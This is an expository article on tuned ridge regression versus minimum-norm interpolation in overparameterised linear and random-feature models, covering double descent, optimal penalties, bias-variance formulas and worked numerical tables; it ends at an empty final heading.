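# Tuned Ridge Regression versus Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Overparameterised Models

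## Ridge regression, minimum-norm interpolation and double descent

Ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation are two ways of fitting a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the least-squares criterion. Minimum-norm interpolation has no penalty. It fits the training data exactly and, where many sets of weights would do so, chooses the set with the smallest norm (overall size). The choice between the two methods matters most for overparameterised models, which have more features than training examples and can therefore almost always fit the data exactly. Statisticians long distrusted exact fits. Interest in them revived after 2018, when researchers drew attention to a pattern they named double descent, in which an unpenalised model's error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again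 as the model grows. For linear models, there are fairly exact answers to the separate question of whether large models keep an advantage when every model gets a well-chosen penalty.

### The linear model and its errors

Take n training examples. Example i has p features, collected in a vector xᵢ, and a response yᵢ, the number to predict. The standard assumption, which Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, also make, is

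yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ,

where β holds the true coefficients and εᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Write X for the n × p matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y for the column of responses. The task is to find coefficients b close to β.

Training error is the average squared prediction error on the training examples, (1/n)‖y − Xb‖². Test error is the expected squared prediction error on a new example, and it is at least σ² because the noise in that example is unpredictable. The risk is the amount by which test error exceeds σ², which equals the expected value of (x₀ᵀb − x₀ᵀβ)² for a new input x₀.

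Risk is the sum of squared bias and variance. If we kept the same inputs, drew fresh noise many times and refitted each time, the fitted coefficients would scatter around an average. Variance is the part of the risk due to this scatter, and squared bias is the part due to the gap between the average and the true coefficients. When p is smaller than n and no feature is redundant, ordinary least squares has no bias, so its risk is all variance.

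With fewer features than examples (p < n), there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no b fits every example. At p = n there is generally one exact fit. When p > n there are infinitely many, and they form a flat set of dimension p − n. Suppose the only example is x = (2, 1) with y = 5. Any b with 2b₁ + b₂ = 5 fits it exactly, including (2.5, 0), (3, −1) and (0, 5), but for a new input (0, 1) these three predict 0, −1 and 5. All three fit the data equally well, so choosing among them requires some other criterion.

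### Two rules for choosing the coefficients

The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest length ‖b‖, where ‖b‖² is the sum of squared coefficients. The three fits above have squared lengths 6.25, 10 and 25. The smallest possible value is 5, at b = (2, 1), which also predicts 5 for the training example. Here b equals x, and in general the point on the line of exact fits nearest the origin is a multiple of x.

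Ridge regression gives up the exact fit. It chooses b to minimise

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

and the solution is b = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Some authors leave out the 1/n, in which case their λ is nλ here. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, trace similar ideas to earlier work on integral equations and ill-posed problems, where the method often goes by the name of Tikhonov regularisation. Statisticians usually credit Hoerl and Kennard, who proposed it in 1970. The original worry was numerical. Least squares has to invert XᵀX, and when that matrix is singular or nearly so the answer blows up or does not exist. Adding nλ to the diagonal (the "ridge") cures this.

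In the small example with λ = 5, the ridge solution is (1, 0.5), which predicts 2.5. The criterion is 12.5 at this solution, with 6.25 from the squared error and 6.25 from the penalty, compared with 25 at the exact fit (2, 1). The prediction rises to about 4.17 with λ = 1 and 4.99 with λ = 0.01. As λ falls towards 0, the ridge solution approaches (2, 1).

That holds in general, which is why the minimum-norm interpolator is also called "ridgeless" least squares. At λ = 0, every exact fit gives the ridge criterion a value of zero, so the minimiser is not unique. For any positive λ, the solution is unique and lies in the row space of X, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. Only one exact fit lies in the row space, and it has the smallest norm. Krogh and Hertz's *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* made the same observation in the early 1990s about linear neural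 networks, where the ridge penalty is called weight decay. With an infinitesimal decay, the solution is the smallest-norm point in the "valley" of exact fits.

Gradient descent reaches the same place with no penalty in sight. This is the procedure that repeatedly nudges the coefficients in the direction that reduces the squared error, and for least squares each step is

b ← b + tXᵀ(y − Xb),

with t a small step size. The added term is always a weighted sum of training inputs. So if b starts at zero it never leaves the row space, and if t is small enough for the procedure to converge, it must converge to the one exact fit in that space. With x = (2, 1), y = 5 and t = 0.1, the steps go (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75), (1.75, 0.875) and on towards (2, 1). The first step happens to land on the ridge solution for λ = 5, a small instance of the kinship between stopping early and penalising. The starting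 point matters, though. From (1, −2), which predicts 0 for the training example just as (0, 0) does, the same procedure ends at (3, −1), an exact fit but not the shortest.

### What the penalty does in each direction

The singular value decomposition makes the difference between the two estimators easy to read. It writes X as a sum of pieces sⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ. The vⱼ are perpendicular unit directions in the space of features, the uⱼ are perpendicular unit directions in the space of examples, and the singular value sⱼ measures how strongly the training inputs vary along vⱼ. Summing over directions with sⱼ > 0, the two solutions are

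minimum norm: b = Σ (1/sⱼ)(uⱼᵀy) vⱼ

ridge: b = Σ [sⱼ/(sⱼ² + nλ)](uⱼᵀy) vⱼ.

Ridge regression multiplies the minimum-norm solution's component along each direction j by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + nλ). The tiny example has only one such direction, with s² = 5, so setting nλ = 5 halves the solution.

The factor is close to 1 where the inputs vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary. With nλ = 1, a direction with s² = 100 keeps 99% of its coefficient, while a direction with s² = 0.01 keeps about 1%. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) gives the matching error formulas for fixed inputs. Along each direction, noise contributes variance σ²/s² to the minimum-norm coefficient and σ²s²/(s² + nλ)² to the ridge coefficient. In the weak direction, ridge therefore reduces the variance from 100σ² to roughly 0.01σ². Ridge also introduces bias by removing a fraction nλ/(s² + nλ) of the true coefficient, which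 is 99% here. This bias is very small if the true coefficient is tiny, but it can be serious if the true signal is mostly in weak directions.

Krogh and Hertz balanced bias against variance and found that the best penalty for a single direction is the noise variance divided by the squared true coefficient along it. On the scale used here, that is nλ = σ²/βⱼ², which does not depend on s. But ridge uses one λ for all directions, and the best value usually differs between them. Much of the later theory is about the resulting compromise.

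There is one more source of error, which no positive penalty reduces. When p > n, the training inputs do not vary in p − n directions, and both estimators put zero weight there. Suppose the true coefficients in the tiny case are (3, −1) and there is no noise. The minimum-norm answer is still (2, 1). It misses the component (1, −2), which is perpendicular to x, so it predicts 2 for a new input (1, 0) when the truth is 3.

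### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows, because small models miss real structure and large ones fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. In one experiment, they fitted linear models to 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using random Fourier features, which are fixed random waves computed from the pixels. When more than one exact fit existed, they used the minimum-norm one.

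Test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, it fell below the lowest point of the U. The limiting model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one. Random forests and a small neural network showed similar curves. The network's interpolation threshold was roughly 40,000 parameters because it had to fit ten outputs for each of 4,000 training images.

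The peak comes from the variance. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) locates it where the sample covariance matrix of the features becomes singular. Adding a feature never raises the smallest singular value of X while p is below n, and never lowers it once p has reached n. Near p = n, some direction therefore usually has a very small s and a large variance σ²/s², because dividing by s turns modest noise into very large coefficients. Beyond p = n, the coefficients can spread over more columns and their norm falls. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten data points on a line. An exact fit with 40 random features has a (rescaled) coefficient norm of about 695 and a jagged curve, while one with 4,000 features has a norm of about 159 and looks smooth.

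Double descent does not contradict the division of risk into bias and variance, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because variance does not keep rising with the number of parameters. If the model already contains every relevant feature, bias grows past the threshold, because the n-dimensional row space covers a shrinking share of the p dimensions. If the model leaves out part of the signal, extra features can also lower the bias, at least for a while, and Hastie and colleagues show that the second descent can then go deeper.

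Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers may have overlooked the pattern, partly because statisticians nearly always regularise flexible models, which hides the peak. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) disagreed that it had been overlooked. They point to Vallet and co-workers, who in 1989 found double descent on artificial data by varying the number of examples instead of the number of features, and to Opper and co-workers, who in 1990 proved for particular settings that the minimum-norm solution improves as one moves away from the peak. Duin published curves much like the modern ones, on real data, in 2000. Some of the same early work found no peak for linear support vector machines, which choose their coefficients by a different criterion, so the peak depends partly on the fitting rule. The historical objection seems right, and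 the 2018 paper's contribution was the name and evidence from a wider range of models.

### What "excess capacity helps" can mean

At any fixed model size, tuned ridge cannot have higher risk than the minimum-norm interpolator, because ridge approaches the interpolator as the penalty shrinks to 0. Comparing models of different sizes is harder, and the claim that extra parameters help may mean any of three things.

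In nearly every example of double descent, a large model beats a model at the peak in test error. Hastie simulated 100 examples with nine inputs and fitted spline models, which use a curve for each input, with between 10 and 271 parameters. Test error for the unpenalised fits climbed to around 2,000 near 100 parameters and then fell steeply. But beating a model at the peak is easy, because a much smaller model or a sensible penalty also avoids this high error.

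A stronger claim is that a large untuned model beats the best small untuned one. Belkin and colleagues reported this on MNIST and said it was the usual outcome in their experiments, but it does not hold in general. Hastie and colleagues proved that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and no relevant feature is left out, the best size for the untuned model is always below the interpolation threshold. In another of their models, where many features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, risk can keep falling as features are added. The comparison also puts the small model at a disadvantage, because only its size limits how much noise it fits.

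The claim that matters in practice is that a large tuned model beats a small tuned one. The double-descent peak generally plays no part in this comparison. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, already noted the finding by Hastie and colleagues that the best penalty removes the double-descent shape. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that routine regularisation, including early stopping, may also be why the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

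Whether test error still falls with model size after tuning depends on the problem. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved for one family of linear models that, with the best penalty at each size, a larger model never has worse expected test error. The improvement may be too small to matter, however. In Hastie's spline simulation, the large unpenalised model easily beat the one at the peak, but the tuned curve was fairly flat and reached its lowest point at about 20 parameters, well below the 100 examples.

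## Risk with and without tuning when all features are equally informative

How much tuned ridge improves on the minimum-norm interpolator depends on the problem. Short formulas give the improvement when the features are isotropic (uncorrelated and of equal variance, set to 1 throughout this section) and the model is correctly specified, meaning that the response is a linear function of exactly the features in the fit, plus noise.

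The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = r²/σ², where r² = ‖β‖² is the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Always predicting zero gives risk r², called the null risk, and a method with higher risk is not worth using.

Under isotropy, the risk equals ‖b − β‖², the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. The inputs vary equally in every direction and give no information about the direction of β. The risk of either method therefore depends on β only through its length, so one large coefficient and a thousand small ones give the same risk if their squares have the same sum.

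The formulas describe a limit in which n and p grow together while the aspect ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. In that limit, the risk converges to a value that does not depend on the particular training set. Hastie and colleagues assume independent features with slightly more than four finite moments, but the features need not be Gaussian. Even small samples can come close to the limit. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, simulated two models with correlated features and found their own limiting formulas accurate with as few as 20 training examples.

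### Risk of the minimum-norm interpolator

The limiting risk, as Hastie and colleagues give it, is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the risk is all variance, and the formula equals σ²p/(n − p). With 100 examples and noise variance 1, this gives a risk of 1 for 50 features, 9 for 90 features and 99 for 99 features.

Above the threshold, the first term is squared bias, which comes from the part of β outside the row space of X. Because the row space has a random orientation, it contains on average a share n/p of β's squared length, and the remaining 1 − n/p, or 1 − 1/γ, lies outside it. With twice as many features as examples, that remaining share is half.

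The second term, the variance, equals σ²n/(p − n), which is the expression below the threshold with n and p swapped. With 100 examples, it is 10σ² at 110 features and σ² at 200. As p grows past n, the variance falls and the bias rises, and their sum has a second dip only if the signal is strong enough.

If SNR is 1 or less, the interpolator has higher risk than predicting zero at every γ above 1. If SNR is greater than 1, it has lower risk than predicting zero once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1), and its risk is lowest at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1). With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the minimum of the second descent is at γ ≈ 1.81, where the risk is 3.47. When γ is below 1, least squares has lower risk than predicting zero only if γ is below SNR/(SNR + 1). In this example, an unpenalised fit therefore has higher risk than predicting zero anywhere between γ = 0.83 and γ = 1.25.

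### Where the peak comes from

The singular value decomposition from the previous section splits the unpenalised risk into one piece per direction. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) has a formula of this kind. In the notation used here it is

risk = r² − Σ (r²/p − σ²/sⱼ²),

with the sum over the directions in which the training inputs vary. Fitting a direction removes r²/p from the risk, which is that direction's average share of the signal, and adds variance σ²/sⱼ². It pays only if sⱼ² is greater than pσ²/r².

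Let dⱼ = sⱼ²/n, the sample variance of the training inputs along direction j. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so every dⱼ would be near 1 if there were far more examples than features. When n and p are comparable, the dⱼ spread out. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the non-zero dⱼ fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². If γ > 1, a share 1 − 1/γ of the p directions has dⱼ = 0.

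At γ = 0.5 the smallest dⱼ is about 0.09. At γ = 0.9 it is about 0.003, so noise adds about 400 times as much error in that direction as in one where dⱼ equals the true variance of 1. At γ = 1 the range of dⱼ extends to zero, and both the average of 1/dⱼ and the variance become infinite. Above γ = 1 the smallest non-zero dⱼ rises again, to 0.17 at γ = 2 and 4.7 at γ = 10.

This is why the peak is at γ = 1. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, attribute the worst overfitting to the small but non-zero eigenvalues (the dⱼ here), and McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, derives the location of the peak and the shape of the curve from the smallest singular value. There is only one peak because an isotropic design degenerates at only one aspect ratio, as *The Zero Pattern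 of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) notes. Designs with more structure can have several peaks.

The length of the fitted coefficients follows the same pattern. Above the threshold, the squared length of the minimum-norm solution tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, this limit is 14.5 at γ = 1.1, nearly three times the true value of 5, and falls to 0.61 at γ = 10, about an eighth of the true value.

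### Deriving the best penalty

Since β has no preferred orientation relative to the inputs, its squared component along any direction averages r²/p. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to write the expected ridge risk as a sum over all p directions of

[(nλ)²r²/p + σ²sⱼ²] / (sⱼ² + nλ)².

The first part of the numerator comes from bias and the second from variance. The derivative with respect to nλ is

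2sⱼ²(nλ·r²/p − σ²) / (sⱼ² + nλ)³.

The bracket is negative for small penalties and positive for large ones, and it is zero at nλ = pσ²/r². Dividing by n gives the best penalty:

λ* = γσ²/r² = γ/SNR.

The best penalty for direction j does not depend on its singular value sⱼ. Every direction also has the same expected squared coefficient, so the same penalty is best for all of them and the usual compromise between directions is not needed.

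The best penalty is larger when there is more noise and when the signal per feature is weaker. It is positive unless the noise is zero. If the ridge criterion omits the 1/n factor, the best penalty is pσ²/r², which does not depend on the number of examples. In a simulation by Nakkiran and colleagues with 500 features, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, it is 125 for every sample size.

Dobriban and Wager obtained the optimal penalty λ* = γ/SNR in the large-sample limit for random coefficients with mean zero and equal variance. Under that assumption, the formula also holds for correlated features. Hastie and colleagues obtained the same result for fixed β and isotropic features. The version by Nakkiran and colleagues requires Gaussian inputs but is exact for any n and p, on average over training sets. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) derives the best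 penalty under both a worst-case and an average-case criterion, and its formula agrees with that of Hastie and colleagues when the features are isotropic and the noise variance is constant.

If the true coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance r²/p, and the noise is normal, then ridge regression with penalty λ* is the posterior mean. No other predictor therefore has lower average risk, so *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) compares models retrained on their own predictions with tuned ridge in this setting.

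Popa, Basu and Wells (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, interpret any penalty λ as a prior belief that the squared length of the coefficients is about σ²γ/λ. This belief matches the true r² when λ = λ*. They find that, when the noise variance is known, Bayesian prediction intervals cover new outcomes at the stated rate if λ = λ*, but are too narrow if λ is larger and too wide if it is smaller.

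The case for ridge does not depend on a prior, however. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann, 2026) cites earlier proofs that, with isotropic features, tuned ridge asymptotically has the lowest worst-case risk over all β of a given length, and that no other rule for shrinking the fit according to its singular values does better. The second result is plausible given the derivation above, in which a single λ is optimal for every direction.

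### The tuned risk in closed form

At the best penalty, the error along direction j simplifies to σ²/(sⱼ² + nλ*). Adding up the p directions gives σ²γ times the average of 1/(dⱼ + λ*). In the large-sample limit this average tends to a quantity called the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law, with the symbol m(−λ*), and the tuned risk is

σ²γm(−λ*).

The name is forbidding, but m(−λ) is only the average of 1/(d + λ) over the spread of sample variances d. Adding λ stops the reciprocal from blowing up when d is near zero. For isotropic features it has the closed form

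m(−λ) = [γ − 1 − λ + √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ)] / (2γλ).

When r² = 5, σ² = 1 and γ = 2, the best penalty is 2/5 = 0.4, and the formula gives m = (0.6 + 1.887)/1.6 = 1.554. The tuned risk is 2 × 1.554 = 3.11, compared with 3.5 for the minimum-norm interpolator.

The table does the same for five aspect ratios. The brackets show each risk's squared bias and variance, calculated with Hastie and colleagues' formula for the ridge risk at any λ. The null risk is 5 in every row.

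| γ | Best penalty λ* | Minimum-norm risk (bias + variance) | Tuned ridge risk (bias + variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 (0 + 1.00) | 0.74 (0.17 + 0.57) |
| 1 | 0.2 | infinite (0 + infinite) | 1.79 (1.09 + 0.70) |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.50 (2.50 + 1.00) | 3.11 (2.71 + 0.40) |
| 5 | 1 | 4.25 (4.00 + 0.25) | 4.19 (4.04 + 0.15) |
| 10 | 2 | 4.61 (4.50 + 0.11) | 4.59 (4.52 + 0.07) |

### How the penalty removes the peak

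Tuned ridge has lower risk than minimum-norm interpolation in every row. The same holds for any γ and any SNR as long as there is some noise, because λ = 0 never minimises the ridge risk. Tuned ridge also always has lower risk than the null risk, which is the limit of the ridge risk as λ → ∞.

Tuning reduces risk most at the threshold. The variance of ridge along one direction is σ²sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + nλ)², which is at most σ²/(4nλ) however small sⱼ is, so any positive penalty makes the peak finite. An unpenalised fit adds more noise than signal in exactly the directions where sⱼ² is below nλ*, and tuned ridge keeps less than half of the fit in those directions. At γ = 1, tuned ridge has a squared bias of 1.09, while the interpolator has none.

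A very small penalty is not enough, though. At γ = 1 the variance for small λ is about σ²/(2√λ), which grows slowly but without limit as λ falls to zero. In the example, λ = 0.01 gives a risk of 4.77 at the threshold, barely better than the risk of 5 from predicting zero. But the penalty need not be very accurate. A penalty five times too small (λ = 0.04) gives a risk of 2.53 and one five times too large (λ = 1) gives 2.41, both well above the optimum of 1.79 but far below 5.

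Past the threshold, the gain from tuning shrinks quickly, from 0.39 at γ = 2 to 0.06 at γ = 5 and 0.02 at γ = 10. Expanding the two formulas for large γ shows that the gain is about σ²/(γ(1 + SNR)). At γ = 10, every non-zero dⱼ is at least 4.7 and λ* is 2, so ridge keeps between 70% and 90% of the fit in each direction, and there is little noise to remove. Nearly all the remaining risk is bias, and 4.5 of it comes from directions in which the training inputs do not vary, which no penalty can reduce.

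The size of the gain from tuning also depends on the noise. At γ = 2 with r² = σ² = 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has risk 1.5, which is worse than the null risk of 1, while tuned ridge has risk 0.78. When the signal is very strong, the difference disappears except at the threshold γ = 1. Dobriban and Wager show that in this limit the tuned risk approaches that of ordinary least squares for γ < 1, and for γ > 1 tuned ridge loses the same fraction of the signal, 1 − 1/γ, as the interpolator. At γ = 1 the tuned risk is σ²(√(1 + 4·SNR) − 1)/2, which grows only like the square root of the SNR. With r² = 100 and σ² = 1, it is 9.5, while the interpolator's risk is infinite.

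### Why the tuned risk rises with γ

The tuned column has no peak, but it rises steadily from 0.74 to 4.59. Each row of the table is a different problem, so this rise does not mean that larger models are worse when the penalty is tuned.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and the total signal r² is 5. At γ = 0.5 there are 50 features, and the squares of their true coefficients average 0.1. At γ = 10 there are 1,000 features, all relevant, and the squares average 0.005. The second problem is harder for any method because the same signal is spread over 20 times as many unknown coefficients, with no more data to estimate them.

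The table is easier to understand as a learning curve. For a problem with 1,000 features, the rows from bottom to top correspond to 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. The tuned risk falls at every step. The minimum-norm risk falls to 3.5 at 500 examples, is infinite at 1,000 and drops to 1 at 2,000, so an analyst who does not penalise can end up with a higher risk by collecting more data. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, also connect the tuned risk's rise with the aspect ratio to its fall with sample size.

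Nakkiran and colleagues proved the learning-curve result without any large-sample limit. For Gaussian isotropic inputs and any fixed β, one more example never raises the expected risk of tuned ridge. This holds because adding a row to X cannot lower any of its singular values, the best penalty nλ* does not change with n, and each term σ²/(sⱼ² + nλ*) shrinks as sⱼ grows. They also showed that the same holds for any fixed nλ above the best value, so extra data can raise the expected risk only if the penalty is too small.

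When a small model is compared with a larger one on the same problem, the small model leaves out features that still affect the response. Their effect acts as additional noise, and each feature added to the model removes some of it. Neither reading of the table describes this comparison.

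## Why a larger model keeps helping once the penalty is tuned

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a larger tuned model is never worse than a smaller tuned one when the problem stays fixed and only the number of features available to the model changes. Their proof covers a simple setting, and later work extended the result to random features.

### A model that uses part of the input

Suppose each input x has D independent standard normal coordinates, and the response is y = xᵀθ + ε, with noise variance σ² and total signal r² = ‖θ‖². A model of size p uses x̃ = Px, where P is a random p × D matrix with orthonormal rows, so x̃ gives the coordinates of x projected onto a random p-dimensional subspace. At p = D, x̃ contains all the information in x. Hastie and colleagues analysed nearly the same setup in the large-sample limit.

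The p new features are again independent and standard normal, so the isotropic formulas of the previous section apply after two adjustments. The subspace contains on average a share p/D of the squared length of θ, so the signal within the model's reach is r²p/D. The rest of the signal comes from the part of x outside the subspace. Because that part is independent of x̃, it acts as additional noise, and the effective noise variance is

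σ̃² = σ² + (1 − p/D)r².

Adding a feature therefore turns some noise into signal. It also adds a coefficient to estimate, but the average squared coefficient is r²/D at every model size.

For isotropic features, the best nλ is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient. Here this gives

nλ* = Dσ̃²/r² = Dσ²/r² + D − p,

so each additional feature lowers nλ* by exactly 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues print an optimal penalty that is D/p times the correct value and describe it as the same for all model sizes. The extra factor arises because their proof mistakenly divides the squared length of the model's p coefficients by D instead of p. The printed and correct values agree only when p = D. The theorem is correct, but anyone using the printed formula for a small model would penalise it far too heavily.

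### Why more data cannot hurt

The proof for model size builds on the one for sample size, which the previous section outlined. The expected tuned risk is an average of Σ σ²/(sⱼ² + nλ*), and an extra example cannot raise it if none of the singular values sⱼ falls. The previous section did not explain why none of them falls.

A new example x adds a row to X and adds xxᵀ to the matrix XᵀX. For any direction v, the sum of squares of the training inputs along v rises by (xᵀv)², which is never negative, so the kth largest singular value of X cannot fall for any k. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the new (k+1)th largest value also cannot exceed the old kth largest. For example, a single training input (2, 1) has squared singular values 5 and 0. Adding the input (1, −1) changes them to 5.30 and 1.70.

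Pairing each training set of n examples with the same set plus one more example then gives the result for the average over training sets. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that it holds for each fixed coefficient vector. A version that only averaged over a prior would be trivial, because the best predictor under that prior could always ignore the extra data.

### Why more features cannot hurt

Adding a feature adds a column to the data matrix instead of a row. The same argument applies to XXᵀ, so the singular values again cannot fall. But the sum also gains a term for the new direction, and both σ̃² and nλ* fall. The printed proof treats σ̃² and the penalty as the same for both models, so it does not quite establish the theorem.

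Rewriting the test error closes the gap. Substituting σ̃² = nλ*r²/D into the isotropic formula gives

test error = σ² + r²(1 − df/D),

where df is the average over training sets of Σ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + nλ*). Statisticians call df the effective degrees of freedom. Each direction contributes the fraction of the unpenalised fit that ridge keeps, so df is at most the smaller of n and p.

Adding a feature raises df because the singular values rise or stay the same, nλ* falls by 1, and the new direction contributes a nonnegative amount. The tuned test error therefore falls with every added feature, as long as there is any signal. This is a slightly stronger form of the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, and it holds for every n, D and θ.

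### The size of the gain

The theorem guarantees an improvement but does not give its size. The table shows the large-sample values when D = 5n, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, for models that use a tenth, a fifth, two fifths and all of the dimensions. With 100 training examples, the inputs would have 500 coordinates. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 6.

| Model size p | Signal in reach | Effective noise σ̃² | Best penalty λ* | Tuned test error | Minimum-norm test error |
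|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5n | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.93 | 11 |
| n | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.85 | infinite |
| 2n | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.70 | 9 |
| 5n | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.19 | 5.25 |

The penalty equals the effective noise in every row only because D/n = r² here. At p = 0.5n, the formula printed in the paper would give λ = 55 instead of 5.5 and a test error of 5.98, which loses about three quarters of the small gain over predicting zero.

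The tuned column falls steadily, with no peak, but the smaller models achieve very little. With 100 examples, the effective degrees of freedom (df) are about 7 at p = 50, 15 at p = 100, 30 at p = 200 and 81 at p = 500. Each unit of df corresponds to 0.01 of test error in this case.

Minimum-norm test errors make increasing the model size look much more beneficial than it is with a tuned penalty. Below the threshold, an unpenalised fit has higher test error than predicting zero at every model size. Above it, the test error is 4 + 5/(p/n − 1), which is less than 6 only when p is greater than 3.5n. Going from 2n to 5n features lowers the minimum-norm test error by 3.75 but the tuned test error by only 0.51. Most of the 3.75 reduction is recovery from the peak at the threshold.

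### From projections to random features

The projection model stops growing at p = D, but a random-feature model can keep growing because we can always draw more features. Each feature is a function g(w, x) of the input x with its own randomly drawn weights w. A common choice is the ReLU feature, which takes a random weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative values with zero.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. With 500 training images, classification error showed double descent as the number of ReLU features grew when the penalty was too small, but not when the best penalty was used. When they instead fixed the number of features at 500 and varied the number of images, the best value of nλ appeared to stay the same, as in the isotropic formula.

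Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) give a theory for this case in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*. They start from the limit of infinitely many features, where ridge regression on random features becomes kernel ridge regression. This method depends on the features only through the kernel, which is the average of g(w, x)g(w, x′) over the random weights w and measures how similar two inputs x and x′ are. A model with p features in effect replaces this average with one over p random draws of w.

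The kernel's eigenfunctions are uncorrelated functions of the input, each with mean square 1. They play the same role as perpendicular directions in linear regression. The eigenvalue μᵢ measures how strongly the random features vary along the i-th eigenfunction. The target function is a sum of these eigenfunctions weighted by coefficients cᵢ.

### The two equations

The theory predicts test error from n, p, the penalty, the noise variance, the eigenvalues and the coefficients cᵢ. It first solves two equations for two unknowns, t and κ. With each feature divided by √p, so that λ has the same meaning as elsewhere, they are

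n = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + t) + nλ/κ,

p = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + t) + pκ/t.

The unknown t is a threshold for learning. On average, the fitted function captures a fraction Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + t) of component i, which Simon and colleagues call the component's learnability. A component with eigenvalue μᵢ = t is half learned, one with an eigenvalue ten times larger is 91% learned, and one with an eigenvalue ten times smaller is 9% learned.

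Let z = ΣLᵢ be the total learnability. By the first equation, z equals the number of examples n minus nλ/κ, the reduction due to the penalty. The second equation similarly limits z to at most the number of features p. So z cannot exceed the smaller of n and p, and it reaches that limit when there is no penalty.

The other unknown, κ, also acts like a penalty. It equals t when the model has infinitely many features and is smaller when it has fewer. Together with λ, it determines how closely the model fits its training data, because the predicted fitting ratio (training error divided by test error) is (λ/κ)².

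There are two equations because both the training examples and the features are random. Several groups had already derived a formula for kernel ridge regression with a single equation, which accounts for the random choice of training examples. With finitely many random features, the eigenvalues in that formula are also random. Simon and colleagues obtained the second equation by averaging over these eigenvalues, using the same result from random matrix theory that underlies the first.

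### Why the formula favours more features

Simon and colleagues write the test error in terms of t, κ and the eigenvalues. Using the second equation to eliminate κ, and writing q = ΣLᵢ², the formula becomes

test error = (B + σ²)/(1 − V), where

B = Σ cᵢ²[(1 − Lᵢ)² + Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)(z − q)/(p − q)],

V = [q + (z − q)²/(p − q)]/n.

B is the error from signal that the model doesn't capture. Dividing by 1 − V inflates this error and the noise, because the model fits part of both by accident. The two terms with p − q in the denominator arise because the number of features is finite, and they vanish as p grows.

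The formula also gives the double-descent peak. With no penalty and p = n, both budgets are fully used, so z = n = p. This makes V = 1 and the test error infinite.

Simon and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with the best penalty, adding features or examples never raises this test error. Adding either always lowers the error if the features can capture any part of the target. The result follows from the formula. Suppose a model has its best penalty, which gives some threshold t. If we add features and adjust the penalty to keep t the same, the Lᵢ do not change, so neither do z and q. Both increases in error from having finitely many features shrink, so the test error falls. Adding examples at the same t leaves B unchanged and lowers V, so the test error falls again.

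The penalty that keeps t fixed is nλ = t(1 − z/p)(n − z). It stays non-negative as n and p grow, so we can always choose it. Retuning the larger model's penalty can only lower its error further.

The projection example shows how quickly tuned test error falls as features are added. D = 5n, r² = 5 and σ² = 1 as before, but each feature is now a weighted sum of the inputs with independent normal weights, so the weight vectors are no longer exactly perpendicular. The formula gives a tuned test error of 5.87 with n features, 5.78 with 2n, 5.59 with 5n, 5.44 with 10n and 5.22 with 100n. The limit is 5.19, the same as for the full projection model. With 5n features, the model can already represent every linear function of the input, but its error is still above the limit because random weights exaggerate some directions and shrink others, so the penalty falls unevenly on them. Adding features reduces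 this unevenness.

Without a penalty, the same example gives a test error of 5.25 + 5/(p/n − 1) above the threshold. The error is 10.25 with 2n features and 6.5 with 5n, and it approaches 5.25 as p grows. Simon and colleagues proved from their formula that, for random features, the minimum-norm test error never rises as the model grows beyond the peak.

### How far to trust the formula

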